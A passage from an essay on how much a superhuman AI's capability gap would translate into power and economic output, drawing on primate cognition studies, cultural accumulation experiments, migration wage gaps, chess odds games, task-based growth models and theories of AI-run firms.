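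|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

These results support Hanson's account. The children were no better than chimpanzees at handling the physical world, but they were more than eight times as likely to solve a problem by copying someone. Herrmann and colleagues argue that this early skill gives children access to everything their society knows. They expect a child who grew up outside any culture to develop few distinctively human abilities.

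The same study gives Yudkowsky's view some support. The chimpanzees had grown up in close contact with people and still hardly ever copied them, so contact with a culture is not enough. Learning from others depends on the brain, and brains had to change before anyone could do it well. The study also compared apes with toddlers, although the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. It therefore cannot show how much of an adult's ability at algebra, for example, comes from teaching and how much comes from another fifteen years of brain development.

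Herrmann and colleagues mention another possible explanation, which is that humans may be especially good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. This would explain why the children also did better at several tasks about physical causes, such as finding a reward by the noise it made. Humans designed and ran the tests, which could have put the apes at a disadvantage, although earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign of this.

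Tests on monkeys suggest an even weaker link between brain size and ability. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to 13 macaques and five baboons, whose brains are smaller than those of apes even relative to body size. The monkeys' results were largely comparable to the apes'. Chimpanzees beat the macaques at spatial tasks and tool use, but at none of the social tasks. The study may have missed real differences because it tested only 18 animals and used tasks built around human skills.

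If the finding is right, the growth in brain size from monkeys to apes added little that these tests can detect, while the growth from apes to humans came with a large gain in social skill. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a later debate, describes a similar pattern in the number of neurons, which roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans. Only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. Equal steps in brain size can thus have very different effects. The same may be true of effective compute, which would undermine any fixed rate for converting compute into ability.

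### How reasoning and culture multiply each other

A computer game can imitate an experiment that no one can run on human evolution, comparing clever but solitary humans with sociable but less clever apes. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015), students had 45 minutes to combine simple resources into tools and then use the tools to make totem poles. Some students played alone, while others played in groups of six and could see one another's inventions and how to make them. Software bots that tried combinations at random also played, both alone and in groups.

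| Average score | Alone | In groups of six | Gain from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bots | 51 | 99 | 2 times |
| People | 181 | 1,461 | 8 times |
| Gain from reasoning | 3.5 times | 15 times | |

Sharing helped people about four times as much as it helped bots, and reasoning helped groups about four times as much as it helped individuals. Because each multiplies the effect of the other, nobody can divide human success into a share from brains and a share from culture. The exact factors matter less, because they depend on how the game awards points and because a bot that guesses at random is a poor stand-in for an ape.

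How people shared information also made a large difference. Groups whose members could see one another's inventions, but not the recipes, averaged 654, less than half the score of groups with full information. Groups of three with full information scored 774. Six players split into three partly connected pairs did about as well as six who saw everything, possibly because the pairs explored more possibilities before sharing them.

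Other research also supports the view that accumulating knowledge over generations can achieve much of what intelligence does. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* cites experiments in which successive groups of people improved a design just by copying the successful versions, although nobody understood why it worked. Accumulation may not require a human brain. According to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, bighorn sheep that people moved to new land did not migrate at first, but over generations they travelled farther and got better at reaching fresh grazing. *The evolution of the concepts of ‘primate culture’ in Western science* describes a continuing dispute over whether other primates accumulate culture, with Japanese macaques that wash sweet potatoes as one of the main examples.

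The effect of population size is less certain. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that tool kits in Oceania and rates of invention tend to grow with population, but that music and language do not clearly evolve faster in larger populations. Adding more AI researchers may therefore help less than the results from Derex and Boyd's groups suggest.

### Whether AI resembles the first humans

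The first humans had to build their culture from nothing, and it took a very long time. Derex and Boyd note that technology became much more complex only well after people with modern anatomy appeared, with a burst about 45,000 years ago. AI begins with most of what people have written down, and a developer can copy everything one system has learned into another. If AI were better than people at using this knowledge, the benefits would not take thousands of years to appear.

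However, humans already have culture, so AI cannot gain the same advantage over them by acquiring it that they gained over chimpanzees. Yudkowsky examines this objection with an example that simple arithmetic can illustrate. Suppose that what a civilisation can achieve depends on how many lifetimes of thought each member can build on. Among a hundred million people who share nothing, each can build on only their own. If everyone can use 1% of what the others learn, each can build on about a million lifetimes. Raising the share to 99% multiplies this by only 99.

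By the same arithmetic, a thousand AIs that share everything can build on a thousand lifetimes, while a hundred million people who share 1% can build on a million. If the 20 million AI researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate shared everything, they could build on 20 million lifetimes. That is 20 times as many as those hundred million people have, but fewer than the 80 million available to today's eight billion people sharing 1%. The example leaves out how fast and how well each AI thinks, and the human knowledge it starts with, but it shows that better sharing gives AI a decisive advantage only if there are a great many copies.

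Yudkowsky doubts that we have already passed all the important thresholds. The printing press brought large gains long after speech and writing, which is hard to explain if the ability to accumulate knowledge was a single step. He also lists abilities that people lack, such as expanding onto new hardware, rewriting their own algorithms and carrying out very long chains of reasoning without error. AI already has the first, and the other two at least in part.

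*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a different objection to the comparison, from the researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at it could go unused for millions of years. AI companies look for anything that makes their products more useful, so they should find such changes early, and usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky answers that evolution selected humans for chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, yet the same brains could also build nuclear plants. He accepts that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for general ability. Christiano's argument is persuasive about how suddenly a gap might open, but it sets no limit on how large the gap could become.

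People would also be better able than chimpanzees to benefit from a more capable mind's discoveries. A drug company can make and sell a medicine that AI designed, even if none of its chemists could have designed it. In this respect people would be more like the latecomers to farming, provided that whoever controls the AI shares its results and that people can still use them.

### The same worker in two countries

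Large differences in income can arise without any difference in ability. In *The Place Premium*, Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett (2008) compared workers who had moved to the United States after growing up and going to school in one of 42 developing countries with workers of the same age, sex and years of schooling who had stayed at home. After correcting for other differences between people who migrate and people who stay, they estimated that a worker from Bolivia, the median country, would earn 2.7 times as much in the United States as at home, and a worker from Nigeria 8.4 times as much.

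The correction is the weakest part of the estimate, because ambitious and talented people may be more likely to migrate. A lottery avoids this problem. Each year New Zealand admits a quota of people from Tonga, chosen at random. McKenzie, Gibson and Stillman (2010), in *How Important Is Selection?*, compared winners who moved with applicants who lost, and found that moving raised earnings by 263%. Chance decided who could go, so a difference in ability cannot explain the result.

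A richer country offers a worker better machinery, roads, colleagues and customers as well as better institutions, so these figures do not measure the effect of institutions alone. The division of Korea in 1945 comes closer to isolating that effect, because it put one people under two systems of government and property. By most estimates, the average income in the South is now more than 20 times that in the North. War, sanctions and foreign aid also played a part, but no one has proposed a gap in inborn ability close to that size.

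Institutions can therefore differ enormously between populations of equal ability. The same AI might also be worth several times as much in one firm or country as in another. So if a firm run by AI earned ten times as much as its human competitors, its profits alone would not show that the AI was far more capable.

### Test scores, wages and growth

Skill affects income, but the estimated effect is much larger for countries over several decades than for individuals. *Returns to Skills around the World* (Hanushek et al., 2015) compared adults' numeracy scores with their pay in 23 countries. A score one standard deviation higher went with a wage about 18% higher. *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?* (Hanushek and Woessmann, 2012) compared 50 countries from 1960 to 2000. Where students scored one standard deviation higher in mathematics and science, income per person grew about two percentage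 points faster each year. Over 40 years, that would make a country more than twice as rich as it would otherwise have been.

One explanation is that skilled people benefit others in ways their wages do not reflect, by producing ideas that other people copy and by doing their jobs better as colleagues and officials. This would be Hanson's kind of accumulation, in which a modest difference in skill grows over time because a whole economy shares the results.

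The other explanation is that the national estimate is too high. Fast-growing countries can afford better schools, and good government may improve both schools and growth. Hanushek and Woessmann tried to rule this out in several ways. For example, they found that among immigrants to the United States, the home country's test scores predicted earnings for those who had gone to school there, but not for those from the same country who had gone to American schools. This is good evidence that schooling raises individual earnings, but it does not confirm the much larger effect on national growth. Komatsu and Rappleye (2017), in *A New Global Policy Regime Founded on Invalid Statistics?*, found a much weaker relationship when they compared test scores with growth in the years that followed.

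If each standard deviation of skill added 18% to wages, a worker six standard deviations better than another would earn only 1.18^6, or 2.7, times as much. A Bolivian worker gains the same factor by moving to the United States. The calculation extrapolates far beyond the range of ordinary adults, and wages may be a poor measure of what an inventor contributes. The AI Futures Project's figure for research taste, a factor of about 1.6 per standard deviation, would give 17 times instead. The two estimates of the value of human skill differ modestly per standard deviation, but over six standard deviations the difference compounds into a sixfold gap in the estimated value of AI.

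### Chess against a stronger player with fewer pieces

In chess, machines are better than people, and both their lead in skill and any handicap they are given can be measured. Skill is measured in Elo ratings, and a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as much as the opponent. The best engines are rated around 3,600 and the best humans around 2,850. Engines' ratings come mostly from games against other engines, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable, but a 750-point lead would mean a score of about 75 to 1.

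In an odds game, the stronger player starts without some of its pieces. In 2016, the chess engine Komodo gave the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura handicaps of about a pawn or two and won their four-game match 2.5 to 1.5. In 2020, Komodo started without a knight, which is worth about three pawns, and lost 5 to 1 to the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon. More recently, a version of the engine Leela trained for such games has beaten grandmasters at fast chess after starting without a knight.

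An extra knight is almost certainly enough to win with perfect play, so the engine has to rely on its opponent's mistakes. People make more mistakes when the engine avoids simple exchanges and keeps the position complicated, and when they have little time. The size of the handicap that skill can overcome therefore depends on the opponent and the time limit as well as the skill gap. Some handicaps are too large for any amount of skill to overcome. For example, a player with only a king can never win.

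Chess may understate the value of skill elsewhere, because an engine can't buy more pieces, recruit its opponent's or invent new ones, whereas a very capable firm can raise capital, hire its rivals' staff and develop new products. Chess may also overstate that value, because an engine is given the complete rules and can examine millions of positions without making a move, while a company developing a drug has to wait for trial results.

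The engine is the only mind in these cases that did not evolve, and it is superior at only one game. The other cases compare humans with one another or with their close relatives. A small difference between species led to an enormous difference in power once one species could accumulate knowledge, while Tongans with the same abilities earned very different incomes depending on the result of a lottery. We can't use either case to calculate how much power AI six standard deviations above the best human would gain from its ability.

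## Why a large gap need not give equally large output

Machines have been far better than people at calculation for decades. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the US economy has kept growing at about 2% a year. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes this comparison from the economist Charles Jones, who points out that people with such computers are not 100 million times more productive. Producing most of what people buy also requires work that faster calculation does little to help.

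### Designers and builders

Imagine an economy of 100 workers that produces only houses. Fifty people design them, fifty build them and everyone earns the same, so design makes up half of costs. Design and building have an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so neither easily replaces the other. If *D* is the amount of design work and *B* the amount of building work, the economy's output is:

output = 2 / (1/*D* + 1/*B*)

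With 50 units of each, output is 50. AI then takes over all the design work. The new output depends on how much more design work the AI supplies than the 50 designers did, and on what the designers do next. The table compares the new output with the original level.

| Design work compared with before | Output if the designers stay put | Output if the designers become builders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 times | 2.00 times |
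| 10 times | 1.82 times | 3.33 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 3.92 times |
| 1 million times | 2.00 times | 4.00 times |
| Infinite | 2 times | 4 times |

Even a vastly superhuman AI can only double output if the designers don't become builders, because 50 builders can put up only so many houses. If all the designers become builders, output can quadruple. Most of the gain comes early. Raising the AI's design work from 10 times the original amount to a million times adds only 10% to output in the middle column and 20% in the right-hand one.

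Large gains in design can add little to output because the price of design work falls as it becomes more plentiful. If the designers don't move to other work, a tenfold increase in design work cuts design's share of costs from 50% to 9%, and a hundredfold increase cuts it to 1%. Any further improvement then reduces a cost that is already very small.

The example leaves out one way in which the quality of designs could matter more than their number. A very good architect might design a house that takes half as much labour to build. If AI did this for every house, each builder would produce twice as much, and the limits would rise from 2 and 4 to 4 and 8. Superhuman ability can still raise output after design has become almost free, but only if it makes the scarce work more productive or unnecessary.

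### Weak links

The house economy is a small version of a *task model*, in which output requires many tasks and either people or machines perform each one. In an early model by the economist Joseph Zeira, the elasticity between tasks is 1, so no task can hold back the rest. Output per worker then grows in the long run at *g*/(1 − α), where *g* is the rate of technological progress and α is the share of tasks that machines perform. If *g* is 1%, raising α from one-third to two-thirds doubles growth from 1.5% to 3%.

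This prediction fits the past badly. Firms automated many tasks during the 20th century, but growth and capital owners' share of income stayed fairly stable. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, explain this with an elasticity below 1. Automating another task gives machines a larger share of the economy, but it also makes machine-made goods cheaper, which shrinks that share. Farming, for example, became far more productive and now makes up a small part of rich economies.

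Economists call the second effect *Baumol's cost disease*, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. Spending shifts towards work whose productivity grows slowly. According to Aghion and colleagues, growth may therefore depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one of their simulations, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth stays steady, and workers still earn about two-thirds of income in the long run, although they perform a share of the tasks that shrinks towards zero. Nearly complete automation is thus compatible with ordinary growth, as long as productivity in the last tasks grows slowly.

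Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what happens if AI becomes infinitely productive at a fixed set of tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks make up a share *s* of costs and the elasticity is σ:

output after ÷ output before = (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Tasks AI does infinitely well | Gain in output at σ = 0.25 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
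| Software, 2% of GDP | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work, a third of GDP | 14% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of all costs, as in the house economy | 26% | 100% | 700% |

At an elasticity of 1, every figure in the table would be infinite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. At that value, infinitely good AI in all cognitive work would raise GDP by just under a fifth, assuming the displaced workers do no other work. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks, doubling the labour there, the same model would give a gain of nearly 50%.

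The elasticity is the main weakness of these estimates. Jones and Tonetti cite another estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, for capital and labour, and the table shows how much a difference of that size matters. Elasticity estimates also come from economies in which machines improved gradually. An economy that had years to reorganise around nearly free cognitive work might find more ways to do without the work that remains scarce.

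Jones and Tonetti also give historical evidence that the range of tasks machines can do has mattered more than how well they do them. A firm replaces a worker when a machine becomes equally cheap, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the same task. If US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while their existing machines kept improving at the actual rate, at least 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been lost.

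The exact percentage is uncertain, partly because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how much firms had automated in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement". An elasticity of 0.1 lowers the loss, but only to 57% of all productivity growth.

### Automating new tasks fast enough

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, accept that bottlenecks matter but argue that growth could still explode. An economy can't buy more people, but it can spend its output on chips to run more AI workers. Those workers produce goods and do research that improves AI and chips. Growth becomes explosive if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

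If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, including research, the threshold is only 13%. Automating 8% would double the economy's steady growth rate. Tasks in chip research count for about ten times as much as those in producing final goods, because chip research has suffered less from diminishing returns. In one simulation, AI automates all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years.

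These figures assume an elasticity of 1. In a house economy with that elasticity, each doubling of design work would raise output by 41%, with no limit on total output. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues acknowledge in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that bottlenecks would weaken the effect, because each extra AI worker would add less than the one before. They argue that AI could take over new tasks fast enough to offset this.

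The house economy can show how. Suppose it involves many tasks instead of two, AI supplies unlimited work on the tasks it can do, and people always move to the rest. Output is then limited to 1/*h*² times its original level, where *h* is the share of tasks left to people. The limit is 4 times if people keep half of the tasks, 100 times if they keep a tenth and 10,000 times if they keep a hundredth. (The ceiling that Tadepalli calculates for research capacity has the same form.)

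If the human share halved every 50 years, output would quadruple every 50 years, which is ordinary growth of 2.8% a year. If the share halved every ten years, growth would be 15% a year. The AI is infinitely good at its tasks in both cases, and the only difference is how fast it takes over new ones.

For growth to keep accelerating, the share of work done by humans has to shrink at a rising rate. The feedback loops make this possible, since a richer economy can pay for more research into automating the remaining work. Davidson and colleagues have shown that fast enough automation would overcome the drag from work not yet automated, but no one has measured whether automation will be that fast.

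They also warn that if the feedback is only just strong enough to make output infinite, getting there could take many decades. In the simplest equation that produces such a path, the growth rate after *t* years is the starting rate divided by 1 − *t*/*T*, where *T* is the number of years until output becomes infinite. An economy that starts at 2% and is 60 years from infinity grows at 2.4% after ten years, 3% after 20, 4% after 30 and 12% after 50. Ordinary growth today is therefore weak evidence that an economy's feedback is below the threshold.

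### From code to products, and from ideas to discoveries

Software offers the best test so far of whether gains on one task reach the final product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier, so that few in the comparison group would be using AI.

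| Stage of the work | Amount after adopting every kind of AI tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but developers released only 30% more software. This pattern fits an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage. At that elasticity, infinitely good design would raise output in the house economy by only 26% if the designers kept designing.

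The gains shrank further when measured by how much people used the new software. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but ratings or downloads showed no rise in any of them in the total use of new apps during their first three months. A growing share of apps failed to reach even a small audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

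Counting releases may understate what AI contributed, because a release with twice as many features still counts as one. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. The marketplace data don't have the first problem and still show the same attenuation.

Science has a similar bottleneck. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They spent most of it on more research. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, writes that nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Scientists also reported a substantial need to verify AI's output.

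These are scientists' own estimates, and a longer backlog doesn't mean that discovery has slowed. A laboratory that runs twice as many experiments can still build up a longer backlog if it has three times as many ideas. The survey is better evidence of what now limits discovery. As Codreanu told Gamble, discovery is still limited by the kinds of task that AI may not yet do well.

### Which bottlenecks greater ability could loosen

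Sceptics of explosive growth point to experiments, construction, energy, regulation and human approval. A far more capable AI would affect each of them differently.

A better researcher can learn more from the same number of experiments. In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026), an AI had to find the law governing a simulated system with three variables and a narrow feature that was easy to miss. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 recovered the true law in all ten trials in which it took at least three measurements across that feature. The difficulty was deciding to look there, which is a matter of research taste.

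Real experiments also take time. Suppose one in ten new drugs succeeds in clinical trials, and a more capable AI picks candidates so well that five in ten succeed. The same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs, but a study of five-year survival would still last five years. Even if every candidate succeeded, the trials would yield only ten times as many drugs. AI could shorten the trials by finding an early sign in the blood that predicts survival, but someone would first have to show that the sign was reliable.

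*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes choosing what to test as the central problem once reasoning is abundant. Google's Co-Scientist generates and ranks biomedical hypotheses, but human experts still chose which ones to test in the laboratory.

Jones and Tonetti give rewiring a renovated building as an example of work that people seem likely to do for decades. AI that was much better at engineering could design buildings that need less work on site and robots that do the rest. Trammell and Korinek find that once machines can do all production work, including making more machines, growth rises dramatically even if people still do the research.

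The time machines take to build more machines would still limit growth. If robots and their factories need a year to produce a second set of the same size, the stock of robots can at most double each year. Better engineering could shorten that time, but the first robot factories would depend on today's builders and suppliers.

Even so, Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* rates the physical feedback loops as more likely than the software loop to keep progress accelerating. It gives the chip-production loop an 80% chance of doing so by itself, the chip-technology loop 65% and the software loop 50%. These figures are judgements about whether progress would accelerate, not how soon.

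If better algorithms let AI do the same work with a tenth of the electricity, an existing power supply can support ten times as much of that work without any new power plants. Growth in steel, transport or housing needs energy for physical processes rather than computation. Better engineering would help there too, but someone still has to build the power plants and transmission lines.

**Regulation.** A law that requires a doctor's signature applies whether an AI is slightly better than doctors or a million times better. Ability can help indirectly, because when an AI has a clear safety record, people lose more by keeping the rule and can argue against it more easily. But legislators may value accountability as well as accuracy, and greater ability does not make an AI accountable. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, count regulation among the main open questions,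 along with physical bottlenecks and the economic value of superhuman skill.

**Human approval** is the one constraint that a larger capability gap could tighten, because people don't read faster when AI produces output faster. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), three teams of researchers worked with AI under time pressure. Of the 33 interactions they logged, they accepted the AI's output in one and recorded no decision in 27. All three teams said they lacked the time to evaluate what the AI produced, but three teams are too few to measure the effect.

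The difficulty of an AI's work, as well as its volume, adds to the checking people must do. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT. Scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed greater expertise. The work of an AI whose reasoning no expert could follow would presumably need even more checking, which people would be less able to do.

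Where no computer can check an AI's answer, people would have to approve work they did not understand. An organisation could already choose to do that with today's AI, so this limit on output depends on trust and liability at least as much as on the AI's ability.

Bottlenecks also limit production more than they limit damage, so the economic value of a capability gap is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that when every link in a chain is necessary, breaking one can do great damage. An AI that is superhuman only at software might add little to GDP but still help someone attack the financial system.

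### What partial automation cannot show

All the evidence from software and science comes from work in which people still perform essential steps. It shows how much those steps limit total output, but not what happens when AI takes over the last of them.

Suppose that in the many-task version of the house economy, AI takes over one more percentage point of the tasks each year. As before, it can do unlimited work on the tasks it has taken over, and people move to the rest.

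| Share of tasks AI does at the start of the year | Growth in output that year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 98% | 300% |

Output quadruples in the first 50 years and rises another 2,500-fold in the next 49. An economist studying only the first 50 years would correctly conclude that tasks were strong complements and that even infinitely good AI had modest effects. The same complementarity causes the later explosion, because removing a bottleneck raises output most when few others are left.

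Jones and Tonetti find the same difficulty in a more realistic simulation, in which automation continues at its historical pace. They compare a future where machines eventually do every task, a future where people always keep 3% of the tasks, and a future in between. Growth eventually explodes in the first and falls to a low rate in the second. For the next 75 years, however, an observer could not tell from growth statistics which future was coming.

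Estimates for scientific research show a similar jump when AI automates the whole process. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions and modelled how far AI could accelerate science. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, AI used to its full ability could take over a median of 38% of the researcher hours in a new project. Output would roughly double in statistics and computer science, and rise 16-fold if AI automated the entire process. The 16-fold figure is a scenario that no field has yet tested.

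The growth rate then depends on how quickly the last tasks are automated. Erdil and Besiroglu consider cases in which full automation eventually makes the world economy 100 times larger. That growth would average about 30% a year over 17 years, but less than 5% a year over a century. They regard slow automation as one of the more compelling objections to explosive growth, but still think it is unlikely to prevent such growth.

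The table also gives no reason to expect AI to automate 98% of tasks. Partial automation is weak evidence against an explosion and no evidence for one.

### From a tenth of a percentage point to 30% a year

Published forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of more than 100. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) compares several. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years. The investment firm ARK Invest considers total growth of 7% plausible, and Epoch AI has suggested that growth could exceed 20% once certain conditions are met.

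Explosive growth usually means growth of 30% a year, a definition from Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). That is about ten times the average since 1900, and at that rate the world economy would double every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% growth a year by 2040.

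| Forecast or scenario | Growth | Tasks AI takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 percentage points a year extra over a decade | Those within reach of recent models |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points a year extra over a decade | Similar, with different data choices |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace | 2.5% a year by 2075 | A share that grows as it has in the past |
| Jones and Tonetti, pace of the computer industry | 9.6% a year by 2040 | A share that grows much faster |
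| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% a year by 2040 | A large share, earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow |
| Davidson and colleagues, simulation without bottlenecks | Infinite output within six years | All software research and 5% of other work |

The first two rows measure productivity growth over one decade and the others measure total growth at a later date, so part of the spread comes from the choice of period. Most of the rest comes from different assumptions about how many tasks AI can do and how soon. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, note that the low forecasts are based only on the abilities of models like GPT-4, while the high ones assume AI that can do almost any intellectual task. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports that many growth models predict growth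 of 20% a year or more once machines can do every task, but that most economists who study AI do not consider recursive self-improvement.

The elasticity between tasks is the other large source of disagreement. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the divide largely to economists' belief in weak links. That belief matters a great deal while humans still do some tasks but not at all once AI does them all, so the disagreement is also partly about task coverage.

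None of these forecasts depends on how many standard deviations AI is above the best human. Jones and Tonetti assume AI is infinitely good at a third of the economy, and find a one-time gain in output of less than a fifth. The models with explosive growth can start from machines that only match people, if the machines can do all the work and the economy can keep making more of them. An AI of modest ability that could also wire houses and care for patients would therefore raise output more than a vastly superhuman one that could only do computer work.

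The size of the gap still matters if only a far more capable AI could do the remaining tasks. Building a robot that can rewire an old house may take much better engineering than people have managed, and an AI six standard deviations above the best engineer might design one years sooner. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Charles Jones expects a long delay, because growth won't accelerate until the vast majority of weak links are removed.

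## How firms and other organisations of AI might differ from human ones

Much of how a firm works reflects human limits that have little to do with intelligence. A new employee takes months or years to train, can do only one job at a time, and leaves with knowledge that colleagues never fully learned. Employees also have interests of their own, so firms pay for supervisors, bonuses and audits. An AI that was no better than a good employee at any task could still avoid most of these limits.

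### What AI could change without being smarter

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel lists ways that AI firms might differ from human ones, though he gives his picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right. He thinks people overlook the collective advantages of AI, which "have nothing to do with raw IQ". Erdil helped develop the essay, although he doubts that a software intelligence explosion will get very far. The two views are compatible because copying can transform a firm even if AIs are no more capable than humans.

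If a firm spends $10 million training an AI to know its products and systems in depth, and then runs 10,000 copies, the training costs $1,000 per worker. The firm can also copy a whole team that has worked well together and give each copy a different project. A firm made of software could even reproduce itself. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that the best companies of 50 years ago have not replaced all the others because they consist of people and so cannot reproduce themselves.

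Copies of an AI could also pool what they learn. A human chief executive relies on filtered reports, while a central AI might learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision its copies handled. Pooling is more speculative than copying, because it requires a way to combine millions of experiences without losing the important ones.

Speed would change a firm's internal work more than its dealings with others, because even very fast AI staff would have to wait for human customers, courts and suppliers to answer.

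AIs, unlike people, can also sometimes inspect one another. Suppose two companies would each profit from cheating the other, whatever the other does. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a solution that software can use but people cannot. Each company could use a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Neither would then gain by switching to a program that cheats, because the other's program would stop cooperating. However, nobody can reliably read an AI's goals from the billions of numbers that make it up today, so checking that two AIs are identical, though easy, does not show that either shares its owner's goals.

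### Coase's theory of the firm

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets work well. A builder could hire a different carpenter every morning, but would have to find one, agree a price and enforce the contract each time. Employing a carpenter avoids most of these *transaction costs*. But supervising and coordinating employees has its own costs, which rise as the firm takes on more activities. As *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) summarises the theory, a firm stops growing when organising one more activity internally would cost as much as buying it on the market.

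AI could lower both costs, so the theory alone doesn't predict whether firms will grow or shrink. In the following example, a firm pays $100 in transaction costs for each activity it buys. The first activity it organises internally costs $1, the second $2, the third $3, and so on.

| | Cost of buying an activity | Cost of organising the *n*th activity internally | Activities the firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
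| Before AI | $100 | $1 × *n* | 100 |
| Both costs fall tenfold | $10 | $0.10 × *n* | 100 |
| Internal costs fall further | $10 | $0.01 × *n* | 1,000 |
| Market costs fall further | $1 | $0.10 × *n* | 10 |

AI makes coordination much cheaper, but a firm can stay the same size, grow tenfold or shrink to a tenth of its size.

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, expect market costs to fall faster in fields where knowledge changes quickly. If every pair of suppliers' systems needs a separate connection, 100 suppliers may need 4,950 connections, but they need only 100 if they all use one shared standard. AI can write and repair the connections, so a thin coordinating firm could buy nearly everything from small specialists. Klein and Wieczorek expect larger firms to survive where production needs a lot of capital or where heavy regulation favours size.

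Their prediction depends on the cost of checking the work. If ten suppliers contribute to a product that fails, someone has to find out which part was at fault. Small firms win only if the cost of these checks grows more slowly than the number of suppliers per task. Klein and Wieczorek also founded a company that builds software for this kind of market, so their prediction calls for some caution. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect AI to reduce the cost of searching, communicating and contracting, but warn that it could congest markets and make prices harder to compare.

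*Structural Dissolution* (2026) argues that the choice between firm and market disappears once a single system does the coordinating. But *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out that someone must still defend an AI's output and answer for it. If coordination cost nothing, the boundary of a firm might mark who is responsible for the work instead of who organises it.

### The case for much larger organisations

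According to Hadfield and Koh, the usual limits on a firm's size seem to come from human nature. People communicate slowly and most would prefer to work less, while AIs can exchange information almost instantly and developers can try to train them not to shirk. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) concludes that AI-run companies could grow much larger than today's. Companies gain from size, for example by spreading fixed costs over more sales, but they stop growing because coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees. If every worker were an AI that shared the chief executive's goals, office politics, internal monitoring and the hiding of information would nearly vanish.

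One gain Dai mentions comes from merging monopolies. Suppose one monopolist makes an engine part for $20 and another builds it into a pump at no further cost. The number of pumps sold is 100 minus the price in dollars. If each company maximises its own profit, the part sells for $60 and the pump for $80. They sell 20 pumps and earn $1,200 between them. A merged company would charge $60, sell 40 pumps and earn $1,600, so customers would gain too. Human companies often forgo such mergers because the larger organisation would be too hard to run.

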